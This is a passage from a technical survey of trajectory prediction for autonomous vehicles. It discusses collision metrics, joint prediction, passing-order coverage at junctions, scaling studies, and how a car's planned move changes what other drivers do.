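Here $b^t_{i,s}$ is the box around road user $i$ at time $t$ in future $s$. IoU is the area where two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. The formula counts a colliding pair once, so the van and the driver would have a scene collision rate of 12.5%, although they collide in 25% of futures.

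Other measures use the distance between predicted positions instead of boxes. *BEVTraj* (2025) counts a collision when one road user comes within 1 metre of another, and *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) uses 2 metres. Distances are quicker to compute but can miss obvious crashes. If two cars 4.5 metres long are one behind the other with their centres 3 metres apart, they overlap by 1.5 metres, but neither threshold counts a collision. Some studies also count trajectories while others count whole scenes, so collision rates are seldom comparable between studies.

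### Generating the whole scene together

Joint prediction removes many of these collisions. The model by Casas and colleagues samples one set of hidden variables for the whole scene, which can represent things like drivers' goals or the next change of a traffic light. A decoder then turns that sample into trajectories for every road user, with no further randomness. In five-second predictions on Uber's own data, the model's scene collision rate was 0.70%, against 4.0% to 8.2% for five models that predicted each road user independently. When the decoder added separate randomness for each vehicle, the rate rose to 8.46%, so most of the benefit evidently came from using the same sample for everyone.

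The planner also did better with these predictions. Its paths led to a collision within five seconds in 2.64% of cases, compared with 3.10% when it used the next best prediction model. This is weak evidence that consistency itself makes driving safer, because the planner did not explicitly use information about which trajectories belonged together. The new model was also more accurate, which could explain the gain. Among the older models, one with a scene collision rate of 2.67% led to slightly more planner collisions than one with a rate of 3.98%.

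Changing only the training objective may not be enough to prevent predicted collisions. When Konstantinidis and colleagues trained a model to match whole scenes instead of individual trajectories, the share of road users in predicted collisions fell only from 0.94% to 0.93%, and position errors grew. Better decoders reduced that share to 0.85%. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024) started from the same base model in *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* and report that the share of scenes with predicted collisions fell from 2% to 1%. They also gave the model a separate decoder for each possible future, which may explain their clearer improvement.

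Regrouping separate predictions afterwards takes less compute than joint training. *BEVTraj* reports low collision rates with this method, but states that it does not replace joint training or tests with a planner in control.

### Penalising collisions during training

Developers can also penalise predicted collisions directly. For vehicles $i$ and $j$ at predicted positions $\hat p_i$ and $\hat p_j$, Asamoah and colleagues use

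$$\ell_{ij}=\max\big(0,\; 2\,\text{m}-\lVert \hat p_i-\hat p_j\rVert\big),$$

averaged over all pairs and time steps. Two cars predicted to be 1.5 metres apart add a penalty of 0.5, and cars more than 2 metres apart add nothing. On recordings from the I-80 highway, 8.7% of predicted scenes contained a pair closer than 2 metres, against 10.9% for the best rival model. The penalty's share of this improvement is unclear, because the researchers tested its removal only for the recognition of lane changes. Increasing the penalty too far also made the trajectories less accurate.

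The design of the penalty also affects how often predicted paths collide. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares ways of combining several training rewards in tests on pedestrians. Compared with the model before this training, one method lowered the collision rate to 2.11%, but another raised it to 2.79%.

Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) explain one reason penalties can fail in *Integration Matters*. They work with diffusion models, which generate trajectories by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Earlier methods applied the penalty to recorded trajectories with noise added. Towards the end of the process, when little noise remains, these trajectories are almost free of collisions, so the model gets little practice at correcting the mistakes it makes when generating trajectories from pure noise. Liang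 and colleagues instead run the whole generation process during training and penalise collisions and off-road driving in the finished trajectories.

The test used recordings of a merge in Germany, with one second of history and three seconds of prediction. Slip, in the last column, is the highest sideways speed of any vehicle, relative to its own heading.

| Method | Off-road rate | Collision rate | Average error | Sideways slip |
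|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diffusion model | 9.03% | 0.42% | 0.20 m | 0.41 |
| Corrections while generating | 3.78% | 0.29% | 0.19 m | 0.34 |
| Reward-based training (DPOK) | 5.45% | 0.03% | 3.45 m | 0.40 |
| Liang and colleagues | 0.30% | 0.00% | 0.18 m | 0.43 |
| Recorded traffic | 0.00% | 0.00% | | 0.02 |

The new method removed the collisions without losing accuracy. DPOK nearly removed them too, but its trajectories were on average almost 3.5 metres from what happened, so its low collision rate is not useful. In every version, the predicted vehicles slipped sideways roughly twenty times as fast as in the recordings. A model can therefore stop predicting collisions but still predict motion that wheels do not allow, unless it also has something like the motion layer described above.

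### Possible paths that nobody would choose

A predicted path can pass tests for physical feasibility and collisions and still be unlikely. Konstantinidis and colleagues show a scene in which one car must yield to another. Their model with the lowest collision rate predicted six futures, including one in which both cars suddenly drove backwards and another in which they stopped abruptly. None included the left turn that one driver made. Reversing and stopping are physically possible. The benchmark scores only the future closest to the recording, so the odd ones did not affect the collision rate.

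Averaging predicted paths can produce equally strange results. The model by Asamoah and colleagues computes one path for staying in lane, one for moving left and one for moving right, then averages them, weighted by probability. If staying and moving left are equally likely, the averaged path ends about halfway between the two lanes. It can be smooth and free of collisions, but hardly any driver would aim for it.

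### When a predicted collision is correct

People crash, so a model that never predicts a collision must sometimes be wrong. Suppose the driver in the open lane is looking at a phone and the van pulls into the gap. A good prediction would give some probability to the two vehicles colliding and stopping almost immediately in front of the self-driving car. The car should then leave itself room to brake. A collision penalty makes the model more likely to change one of the paths, for example by predicting that the distracted driver will brake in time. If the self-driving car is involved in the conflict, the same penalty makes the model more likely to predict that other road users will cooperate.

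Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019) argue in *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors* that prediction methods that treat drivers as rational planners tend to give safe, feasible paths, and so may miss a real danger. Their system therefore combines such a method with one learned from recordings, which can include risky or mistaken driving. As it observes a driver's movements, the system compares them with both kinds of prediction and adjusts how much weight it gives each. It still reduces the probability of irrational paths that look infeasible, so there remains a tension between predicting dangerous driving and keeping predicted paths feasible.

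Another compromise is to limit where the penalty applies. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) fine-tunes its predictor only on position error, leaving out the collision cost.

None of this justifies the high collision rates of separate prediction. Real collisions are far rarer than the 4% to 8% that Casas and colleagues measured for independent models, so nearly all of those predicted collisions were mistakes. Even when a predicted collision is justified, the motion predicted after it is usually wrong, because most models do not represent impacts and their predicted paths take the two vehicles through each other.

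Ideally, a model would predict collisions about as often as they happen in similar situations, but ordinary recordings are a poor guide to that frequency. The German merge data contain no collisions, and the method of Liang and colleagues assumes that its training data contain no violations of the rules it enforces. On such data, a model that correctly gives crashes a small probability scores worse than one that gives them none.

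## How many participants multiply the possible outcomes

The negotiations described so far involved two or three vehicles. Each additional road user adds far more possible outcomes than the one before, but most models still predict only five or six joint futures.

Suppose four cars reach an all-way stop, where no road has priority. All four need the same patch of road, so only one can pass at a time. Any of the four can go first, any of the other three second, and so on, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Five joint predictions can cover at most five of these orders, or about 21%. In general, $N$ cars form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs and can pass in $N!$ orders.

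| Cars | Pairs | Orders | Most that five predictions can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 83% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 21% |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 4% |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 0.7% |

Even when a model predicts each car's motion separately, the possible outcomes multiply. Six predicted trajectories for each of four cars combine into $6^4 = 1{,}296$ possible scenes. Chen, Ivanovic and Pavone (2022) explain in *ScePT* that a planner soon runs out of computing time if it considers every combination. If the planner instead avoids every predicted trajectory, it may find no way through and stop the car.

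### Why most orders drop out

Most real junctions allow fewer orders than this one. Cars queuing in a lane cannot overtake each other, so six cars merging from two lanes of three can do so in only 20 orders, not 720. The cars' paths can also reduce the number of outcomes. If the four cars at the all-way stop come from four directions and all drive straight on, those facing each other can go at the same time. Only four pairs of cars then conflict, which leaves 14 distinct outcomes.

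Traffic rules narrow the possibilities further. At an American all-way stop, drivers are supposed to go in the order they arrived. If everyone can see who came first, one order is much more likely than the rest, although a model should keep some probability for drivers who go out of turn. Distance makes other orders unlikely, since a car still ten seconds away will rarely go before one already waiting.

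Some outcomes are possible in theory but don't happen in practice. *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference* (2020) describes traffic with braid theory, the mathematics of strands that cross over and under each other. Two cars could circle each other any number of times while crossing a junction, but if both drivers want an efficient path without a collision, only two braids remain, one for each order in which the cars can cross.

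A self-driving car also does not need to predict every detail of the order. If it is one of the four cars, it most urgently needs to predict which of the other three will pass before it, and there are only eight possibilities. The order among those three still affects how long it waits.

The factorial is therefore an upper limit, and the number of plausible orders is usually much smaller. That number is largest when several drivers arrive together and none has a clear claim to go first. The outcome is also hardest to predict in these cases, as in Siebinga's evenly balanced merges.

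### Reading the order from two trajectories

To check whether a model has predicted the right order, researchers need a way to read it from the trajectories. Hugenholtz and colleagues use the direction of an imaginary line from one car to the other. Let $\theta_i$ be the direction of the line from car B to car A at time step $i$. The total rotation over $N$ steps is

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i\right),$$

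and its sign shows who passes first.

For example, suppose car A is 20 metres south of a crossing and heading north, while car B is 20 metres west of it and heading east. The line from B to A points south-east. If A crosses first, it may be 10 metres north of the crossing when B is still 10 metres west. The line then points north-east, having turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. If B crosses first, it may be 10 metres east of the crossing when A is still 10 metres south. The line then points south-west, having turned 90 degrees clockwise.

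The test works even if the predicted positions are several metres off, because it depends only on the direction of rotation. Earlier versions had a third class for pairs that hardly rotate, such as one car following another. Hugenholtz and colleagues removed it, so every pair of trajectories counts as one order or the other. The drawback is that when a model predicts that both drivers will hesitate and stop, the method still assigns an order based on whatever small rotation took place.

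### The last moment when both orders are possible

A model should predict that either car could go first only while both orders are still possible. To find out how long that is, Hugenholtz and colleagues keep each car on its recorded path and change only its speed. At every time step, they simulate one car accelerating while the other brakes, and then the reverse. An order is still possible if its simulation ends without a collision. The test ends at the last time step when both orders are possible.

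The simulated cars speed up and brake at no more than 1.47 metres per second squared, a limit taken from research on passenger comfort. At that rate, a car travelling at 5 metres per second can stop within 8.5 metres. If two such cars are each 20 metres from a crossing, either can still give way. Once one car is almost at the crossing and the other has slowed, they can cross in only one order.

Drivers can brake much harder than this. From 10 metres per second, a comfortable stop takes 34 metres, but braking at 8 metres per second squared stops the car in just over 6. The method therefore rules out some orders that a driver could still bring about with an emergency stop, and it does not test whether models predict such late changes of mind.

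### How often models miss an open order

Hugenholtz and colleagues applied this method to nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes lasting 20 seconds each. They looked for pairs of vehicles that started on different paths and later used the same stretch of road within six seconds of each other. Of the 16,756 pairs recorded at the same time, only 351 (2.1%) met these conditions. The validation set, the part of the data reserved for testing models, contained 41 of these, and six of the 41 had recordings that covered the full six seconds before the vehicles' order was settled.

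In many scenes of the Waymo Open dataset, the self-driving car reaches its destination without having to yield to or coordinate with anyone, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). To create a harder test, the researchers ranked 10,000 scenes by how often the car's path crossed those of other road users and kept the top 200.

The main model in the nuScenes test was AgentFormer, which predicts five joint futures. Hugenholtz and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods. The first keeps every vehicle at its current speed and heading. The second, called an oracle, is given the path each vehicle will take but not its speed. It combines braking, accelerating and steady driving for the interacting vehicles, discards combinations that lead to a collision, and keeps the five with the highest average speed. In the first three rows of the table,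 a sample is one pair at one moment, and all predictions cover six seconds.

| | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely prediction shows the right order | 74.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| At least one prediction shows the right order | 89.3% | 80.6% | 100% |
| An open order is missing from all predictions | 69.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Most likely prediction still wrong just before the order is settled | 4 of 41 pairs | 1 of 41 pairs | 0 of 41 pairs |

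A constant-velocity model predicted the right order more often than AgentFormer's most likely prediction did. This fits Siebinga's finding that the cars' positions and speeds largely decide who goes first. But a constant-velocity model predicts only one future, so whenever either car could still go first, it misses one of the two possible orders.

AgentFormer's measured mode collapse rate of 69.8% is less alarming than it sounds. It counts the failure to predict any order that was possible within the comfort limits, even one that hardly any driver would have chosen. The rate also rose as the cars came closer to settling their order, when the alternative was becoming less likely. It is more worrying that in 10.7% of samples, none of the five predictions showed the order that then occurred. For two of the 41 pairs, this was still true just before the order was settled.

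AgentFormer's predictions for one pair were unstable. Both orders remained possible over eleven time steps, half a second apart. AgentFormer at first predicted only the order that later happened. For two steps it predicted both orders, with the opposite one as most likely, and then it went back to predicting only the first. It therefore missed a possible order in nine of the eleven steps, a mode collapse rate of 82%. A planner that relied on the most likely prediction might have begun to change its plan and then had to reverse the change a second later.

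Hugenholtz and colleagues attribute the oracle's misses to the exponential growth in the number of outcomes, because five predictions cannot cover them all. However, their measure checks each pair of cars separately. If four cars can pass in any order, predicting one order and its exact reverse is enough to satisfy the measure, because together they show every pair both ways. Some of the oracle's misses may therefore come from its bias toward fast futures. A model could also get a perfect score while predicting only two of the 24 orders.

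The results are a weak guide to current models. AgentFormer dates from 2021, and with 41 pairs, one pair changes a result by 2.4 percentage points. Hugenholtz and colleagues also tested a second learned model, Categorical Traffic Transformer, but could not reproduce its published results. The version they downloaded gave identical predictions for every mode and none for some vehicles. They have published their code, so others can repeat the test with newer models and larger datasets.

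### A newer measurement

The more recent *Future-Interactions-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Braid Theory* (Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues, 2026) uses braids to score predictions on Waymo's interactive scenes. For each pair of vehicles, the researchers take the viewpoint of one and record whether the other draws level with it and, if so, on which side. In the crossing example, A draws level with B on reaching B's road. If B is still on the left at that moment, A passes first, and if B is already on the right, B has passed first. The researchers then repeat this from the other vehicle's viewpoint.

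In a newer test of QCNet, a model from 2023, the most likely joint prediction had the right label 86.0% of the time, and the best of six had it 95.1% of the time. These figures are not comparable with AgentFormer's lower ones, because the newer test includes pairs of vehicles up to 50 metres apart. Many of those pairs never draw level, so their label is easy to predict. The test also does not check whether both orders were still possible. Scoring the best of six predictions shows whether any of them matched what happened, but not whether the model left out other realistic outcomes.

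### Ways to handle the growth

Chen and colleagues divide a busy scene into small groups of road users. They first extend each road user's current motion in a straight line at constant speed and link pairs that would come close to each other. A standard algorithm then divides the resulting network into groups of limited size. The model makes joint predictions within each group and ignores interactions between groups.

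Splitting people into smaller groups greatly reduces the number of combinations. In Chen and colleagues' pedestrian tests, each person had six possible hidden states, which represent different kinds of future. Eight people in a single group would have $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, combinations, while two groups of four would have 1,296 each. Chen and colleagues also found that nearly all the probability within a group typically fell on fewer than ten combinations.

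On nuScenes, predictions were most accurate with groups of up to four, where the final position error after four seconds was 2.58 metres, compared with 2.68 metres for groups of up to two and 2.90 metres for groups of up to six. Small groups leave out neighbours that matter, while large ones have too many combinations for the model to handle well. Accuracy also fell in dense crowds, where the algorithm had to put people who were affecting each other into different groups. In traffic, a bad split could separate a driver who is about to yield from the driver who benefits.

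Another approach is to predict the order in which cars go as well as their paths. For four cars, a model can predict which car goes first in each of the six pairs instead of choosing among 24 orders. If it predicts each pair independently, however, 40 of the 64 possible combinations are circular, with A before B, B before C and C before A, so they don't give a possible order. Some earlier models chose pairs of drivers whose paths would cross, labelled one driver as the leader, and predicted the other's response. Azevedo and colleagues object that many interactions involve more than two road users, and that one driver can influence another even if their paths never cross.

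Azevedo and colleagues instead train a model to predict the braid labels for all nearby pairs together with the trajectories, using the same internal description of each future for both tasks. For QCNet on Waymo's data, this reduced the joint final displacement error of the best of six predictions by 5%, from 4.53 to 4.32 metres. A related model already designed for joint prediction improved by only 1%. The share of correct labels rose slightly, from 86.0% to 87.0% for the most likely prediction and from 95.1% to 95.2% for the best of six.

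The gains were concentrated in about 2% of scenes, where the best of the six predictions matched more of the real crossings than before and its final error fell by an average of 1.5 metres. The method can also make a model overconfident. In one example, the model was so confident about one type of crossing that its predictions left out the possibility of one car going straight while the other turned left. The labels also omit the timing of crossings, so a planner would still have to get it from the trajectories.

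Developers can also try to make better use of the few futures a model predicts. The model by Zhou and colleagues predicts its futures in sequence. Its training rule corrects the earliest one that comes close enough to the recording, rather than the closest one, and lowers the confidence of all the others. This encourages later predictions to differ from earlier ones, because repeating them brings no benefit in training. When predicting one road user at a time, the model missed slightly less often than QCNet (12.1% against 12.5%), but its average error was slightly larger. Neither result measures whether the additional variety includes different passing orders.

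### Sampling more futures

A model that generates random futures can cover more outcomes by generating more samples. If all 24 orders at the all-way stop were equally likely, a perfect model would need about 91 random samples on average to generate each order at least once. With six cars, which have 720 possible orders, it would need more than 5,000.

Baniodeh and colleagues sampled between 8 and 1,024 futures for each scene from Waymo's models, then reduced each set to six. More samples made the final six more accurate and more varied, but each model reached a point where further samples added little. Beyond that point, drawing fewer samples from a larger model was more efficient.

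Sampling is unlikely to reveal an outcome unless the model gives it a reasonable probability. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 7.7% chance of appearing at least once in 8 samples and is almost certain to appear in 1,024. If the model wrongly gives the same outcome a probability of one in a million, even 1,024 samples have only a 0.1% chance of including it. An outcome that does appear can still be lost when the software reduces the samples to six.

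### Whether larger models and more data solve the problem

If a model gives a realistic outcome too little probability, better training may help. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters, to find out how performance depends on model size, data and computing power. The best size $N$ and the best number of training examples $D$ both grew with the computing power $C$:

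$$N\propto C^{0.63},\qquad D\propto C^{0.44}.$$

With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and uses about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing power, it has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model and needs far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because recordings consist mostly of simple behaviour such as driving straight, so a model needs many recordings to learn the less common kinds.

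The researchers also adapted the models to drive a simulated car, and counted a scenario as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than a human driver. Models trained with more computing power failed less often. Their training error, however, began to level off towards a minimum. Part of that remaining error may come from real uncertainty about what people will do, and part may come from limited data or inputs that leave out useful cues.

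This is good evidence that scale improves predictions in general, but it does not show what happens to rare outcomes. The study did not measure passing order, and its main figures are averages. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026), a study of navigation models trained on web videos, writes the average error of a model $f$ as

$$R(f)=\sum_z p(z)\,r_f(z),$$

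where $p(z)$ is how often a situation $z$ occurs and $r_f(z)$ is the model's error in it. Suppose the error is 1 metre in 99% of cases and 10 metres in the remaining 1%. The average is 1.09 metres. Halving the error in the rare cases lowers the average to 1.04 metres, and so does a 5% improvement in the common ones. A falling average therefore does not reveal which of the two has improved.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied what driving models learn as their training data grow. They trained models on up to 80,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset, then used simple classifiers to extract each network's predictions of where nearby vehicles would be from its internal values. In the model trained to imitate human drivers, the accuracy of the extracted predictions improved up to about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off. It rose most for vehicles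 driving straight and those without a clear type of movement, and much less for vehicles turning or reversing.

The researchers also examined simulated runs that ended in a collision. The imitation model showed little sign of anticipating the position of the vehicle it was about to hit until roughly the last second, too late to avoid the collision. A model trained by trial and error crashed much less often, but it also showed signs of anticipation mainly in the last second. More data had taught the models to ignore distant vehicles, but not to identify in time the vehicle they were about to hit.

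The 80,000 scenes total only about 200 hours, less than 1/2,000 of the driving in Waymo's study, and the classifiers could locate vehicles only to within squares 12.5 metres wide. Much larger models may do better, but the 80,000-scene study shows that driving performance can improve with scale while the prediction of critical vehicles lags behind.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of data matters as well as the amount. Baniodeh and colleagues cite research on 30,000 hours of driving in which a larger share of rare scenarios brought significant gains. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns ordinary videos into synthetic training scenes and finds that they make driving models more robust in rare events, but that the benefit depends on how closely the scenes resemble those events. Repeating the few existing recordings of rare events is easier, but according to *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning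 Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025), it can lead to overfitting, in which a model learns the particular examples instead of the general behaviour.

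## How the car's own move changes what others do

A self-driving car is part of the traffic it predicts, and this remains a difficulty even though more data and larger models improve predictions. At the lane closure, the driver behind the gap may slow down if the self-driving car drifts towards the lane line, but has little reason to if it stays back. The planner needs a prediction to choose a path, but the correct prediction depends on which path it chooses. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues call this a circular dependency in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026). Developers have tried several ways around it, and each fails differently.

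### Predicting first and planning second

The simplest design, and the usual one, predicts first and then plans, which ignores the car's influence on other road users. The prediction model does not take the plan as an input, and the planner discards any path that comes too close to the predicted positions.

Predicting what other road users will do without accounting for the car's own move works in most traffic, because most of them would do much the same whatever the car did. In dense traffic, it can leave the car stuck. Suppose the model gives each driver in the lane the car needs to enter a 60% chance of yielding, and the planner rejects any path with more than a 1% chance of a collision. The planner rejects each gap in turn, even though the chance that five drivers in a row would all refuse to yield is only about 1%. The car never moves over, because it evaluates each gap separately and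 does nothing to find out who would let it in.

Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* says it occurs when the surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues point out in *INTERACT* (2026) that more accurate predictions do not solve it. If the driver would close the gap when the car stays in its lane, even a perfect prediction of that case shows a closed gap.

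Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, an earlier paper with the same main title, tested a remedy in a university cafeteria. Their robot had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd, and they completed 488 runs. The cooperative version starts with separate predictions for the robot and each person, then multiplies the probability of each combined future by

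$$\psi=\prod_{i<j}\prod_t\left(1-\alpha\,e^{-d_{ij}(t)/2h^2}\right).$$

Here $d_{ij}(t)$ is the distance between agents $i$ and $j$ at time $t$, $h$ sets the safety margin, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly that margin applies. This makes futures in which two paths nearly touch improbable, regardless of which agent moves aside. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combined future, so its plan relies on people making some room.

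A robot planner that expected no cooperation from pedestrians behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. The cooperative version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. However, an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. Pedestrians can also step aside at the last moment more easily than a driver can make room for a merging car.

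### Predicting the response to each plan

In plan-conditioned prediction, the model receives a candidate plan for the car and predicts how others would respond. In a 2021 Waymo paper, *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues phrase the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The planner can then compare another driver's predicted response if the car merges with the predicted response if it waits.

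Models that predict step by step need little change to account for the self-driving car's planned moves. At each step, the software replaces the car's predicted move with the planned one, and the model predicts the next step from there. Chen and colleagues used this kind of substitution to make two cars in a recorded scene brake to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. Their model predicted that one following car would brake and another would change lanes. A version trained without a penalty for predicted collisions predicted that both following cars would run into the cars ahead.

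Predictions conditioned on the car's own plan usually fail by making the car too assertive. Ullrich and colleagues report that they lead to more aggressive driving, while unconditioned predictions make the car more passive. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the aggression to a built-in assumption that the self-driving car acts first and everyone else adapts. A planner can learn to rely on others always making way, and collision penalties in training can reinforce this.

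Most public benchmarks would not reveal this. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that benchmarks typically score predictions made without reference to any plan for the self-driving car. Each recording also shows only one future, so it cannot directly confirm a model's predictions for plans that nobody carried out.

### Why a merge can look safer than it is

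The recordings themselves are another source of overconfidence. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 encounters at lane closures like this one, all with a person driving the merging car. In 600 of them, the driver in the open lane would yield. The person merging judges this from the other driver's speed and position, and perhaps a wave, and is usually right.

| | Merger enters | Merger waits | Total |
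|---|---|---|---|
| Driver would yield | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Driver would not yield | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the 600 mergers who entered, 570 met a driver who yielded. A model trained on these recordings will learn that drivers yield to 95% of cars that enter. But the mergers entered because they expected the driver to yield. A self-driving car that enters without reading the signs meets all kinds of drivers, and only 60% of them yield. In the notation of causal statistics,

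$$P(\text{yield}\mid \text{enter})=\frac{570}{600}=0.95,\qquad P(\text{yield}\mid do(\text{enter}))=\frac{600}{1000}=0.60 .$$

The $do$ notation means that something outside the usual decision process forces the action. The planner predicts a conflict in 5% of merges, but one occurs in 40%.

The 60% figure is right if entering does not change whether the driver yields. If half of the 400 unwilling drivers would brake for a car that was already moving over, the true figure would be 80%. The table can't show which figure is right, because it doesn't separate the merger's influence on drivers from the merger's skill at choosing them.

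Using the same signs as human mergers would help a self-driving car. Suppose the only sign is whether the other driver has eased off, and human mergers enter exactly when they see it. Of the drivers who ease off, 95% yield, compared with 7.5% (30 of 400) of those who don't. A self-driving car that enters only when it detects this sign can do so as safely as people do. But the model has no examples for predicting what happens if the car enters without the sign, because no human merger in the recordings did so.

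Statisticians call this the difference between seeing and doing, or between observational and interventional probabilities. According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the two can differ by any amount, even when the intervention is very small. Mistaking the observational probability for the interventional one can also make an action look worse than it is. In a simulated robot task in *CAR-DESPOT* (2023), the chance that a move would have a certain outcome was 19% when estimated from observational data, but 72% when the robot chose the move itself.

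### How a planned path gives away the future

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, showed that the same problem affects plan-conditioned models even when they are given every car's past motion. A human driver may merge two seconds from now because another driver slows down one second from now. A model that receives the whole planned path at once can infer from the later merge that the other driver must have slowed down first. It then predicts that the other driver will react to a plan they don't know about.

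Tang and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the robot car would normally give way. Instead, it accelerated at 5 metres per second squared until it reached 10 metres per second. The observational prediction, based on how the cars behave when both follow the human driver model, was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers simulated the forced manoeuvre 10,000 times, the human did not always yield, and some runs ended in collisions. When the human did yield, they began braking much later than predicted.

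They then tested Trajectron++, an older prediction model that accepts a plan as input, on nuScenes. They split the self-driving car's six-second future path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved predictions of other road users' first two seconds. The last four seconds of the path accounted for about 39% of the improvement in average position error, although they should not help at all, because nobody can react to a move that has not happened yet. The total improvement was only about 2.4 centimetres, probably because most recorded scenes involve little negotiation.

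The leak came from a part of the network that summarised the whole planned path before prediction began. When the researchers blocked it, the later parts of the path no longer had any effect on average. The model also scored worse on one standard measure, the probability it gave to what road users really did. Compared with a model that received no plan, the leaking model improved by 13.4% on this measure and the corrected one by only 4.8%, so a benchmark that ranks models this way would favour the leaking model.

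*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) uses the term causal consistency to mean that later parts of the plan cannot affect earlier predictions. Models that predict step by step, substituting the car's planned moves one at a time, have this property. But they can still infer too much from the moves themselves. If human drivers start to merge after another driver waves them in, and the recordings leave out the wave, the model learns that drivers yield to cars that start to merge. It will then predict that they yield to a self-driving car even when nobody has waved it in.

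Tang and colleagues also recommend checking whether a plan is too unlike the training data for the prediction to be reliable. Without this check, a planner that compares many plans may pick one because the model's errors make it look better than it is.

### Treating the merge as a game

Game-theoretic planners assign aims to both the car and the other road user, and usually search for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither could do better by changing only its own. Finding an exact equilibrium takes too long in traffic, so many planners use iterative best response, which fixes one road user's choice, finds the other's best reply, then switches sides and repeats.

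Suppose that at the lane closure, either side scores 2 points for going first, 0 for giving way and −10 for a collision. If the self-driving car starts from a 60% chance that the driver yields, entering has an expected score of $0.6\times2-0.4\times10=-2.8$, so it waits, and the driver's best reply is to close the gap. If the car starts from 95%, entering has an expected score of $0.95\times2-0.05\times10=1.4$, so it enters, and the driver's best reply is to yield. Both results are Nash equilibria, and the starting prediction determines which one the planner finds. If the planner starts from the misleading 95% in the recordings, its calculation makes it seem certain that the driver will yield, even though the initial guess was overconfident.

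Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, soften this with a planner called BIBeR. It starts with separate predictions for the other road users and a set of candidate paths for the self-driving car. In each round, it scores every trajectory for collisions, progress and comfort, given the current probabilities of everyone else's trajectories. It then updates the trajectory's weight $w$ from its score $R$:

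$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}\,e^{cR}.$$

The confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the game has predicted that road user's recent movements compared with the original model. Suppose yielding scores one point more than closing the gap. One round then raises the probability of yielding from 60% to 80% if $c$ is 1, but only to 62% if $c$ is 0.1. If the driver does not behave as the game predicts, the planner goes back to relying on the original prediction.

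This protects the car only once the driver's behaviour is visible. After one second, the positions of a driver who yields and one who closes the gap still differ by just one metre. Mustafa and colleagues also object to game-theoretic planning more generally, because the computation grows quickly with the number of road users and because human drivers are often inconsistent or only partly rational. The drivers in Siebinga's merging experiment, for instance, seemed to keep any plan that was good enough instead of looking for the best one.

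### Keeping a fallback for each mode

A planner can also delay the decision. Contingency planning prepares one continuation for each mode and makes them all begin in the same way. With $M$ predicted futures, Chen and colleagues choose plans that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,J(\text{plan}_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad a_0^1=a_0^2=\dots=a_0^M .$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of future $i$, $J$ is the cost of the matching plan and $a_0^i$ is that plan's first control command. Each plan must avoid collisions only in its own future. The car carries out the shared first command, then observes the traffic and plans again.

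At the lane closure, both branches might begin with the car matching the speed of the open lane and drifting towards the line. In one branch it then enters the gap, and in the other it stops before the roadworks. If the car is also travelling at 5 metres per second, a comfortable stop takes 8.5 metres, so it can delay the choice for about eight seconds before it has to brake. A planner without branches would have to choose much earlier.

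The weakness is that the plans may separate too early. Chen and colleagues' planner shares only the first command between plans, so it assumes that the car will have identified which future is happening by the second. If a command lasts half a second, yielding and closing the gap differ by only 25 centimetres at that point, so the plan may rely on information that the car will not have. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a longer shared beginning. It samples several possible beginnings and several long-term futures for each, then chooses a plan that performs well across all the futures that follow from its beginning.

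Separate branches also take a lot of computation when many road users each have several modes. *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) therefore uses one plan that keeps a minimum distance from every predicted trajectory. With four cars that have six modes each, the plan has to avoid 24 trajectories instead of handling 1,296 combinations. But there may be no path into the gap that is safe both if the driver yields and if the driver closes it, in which case the car freezes again.

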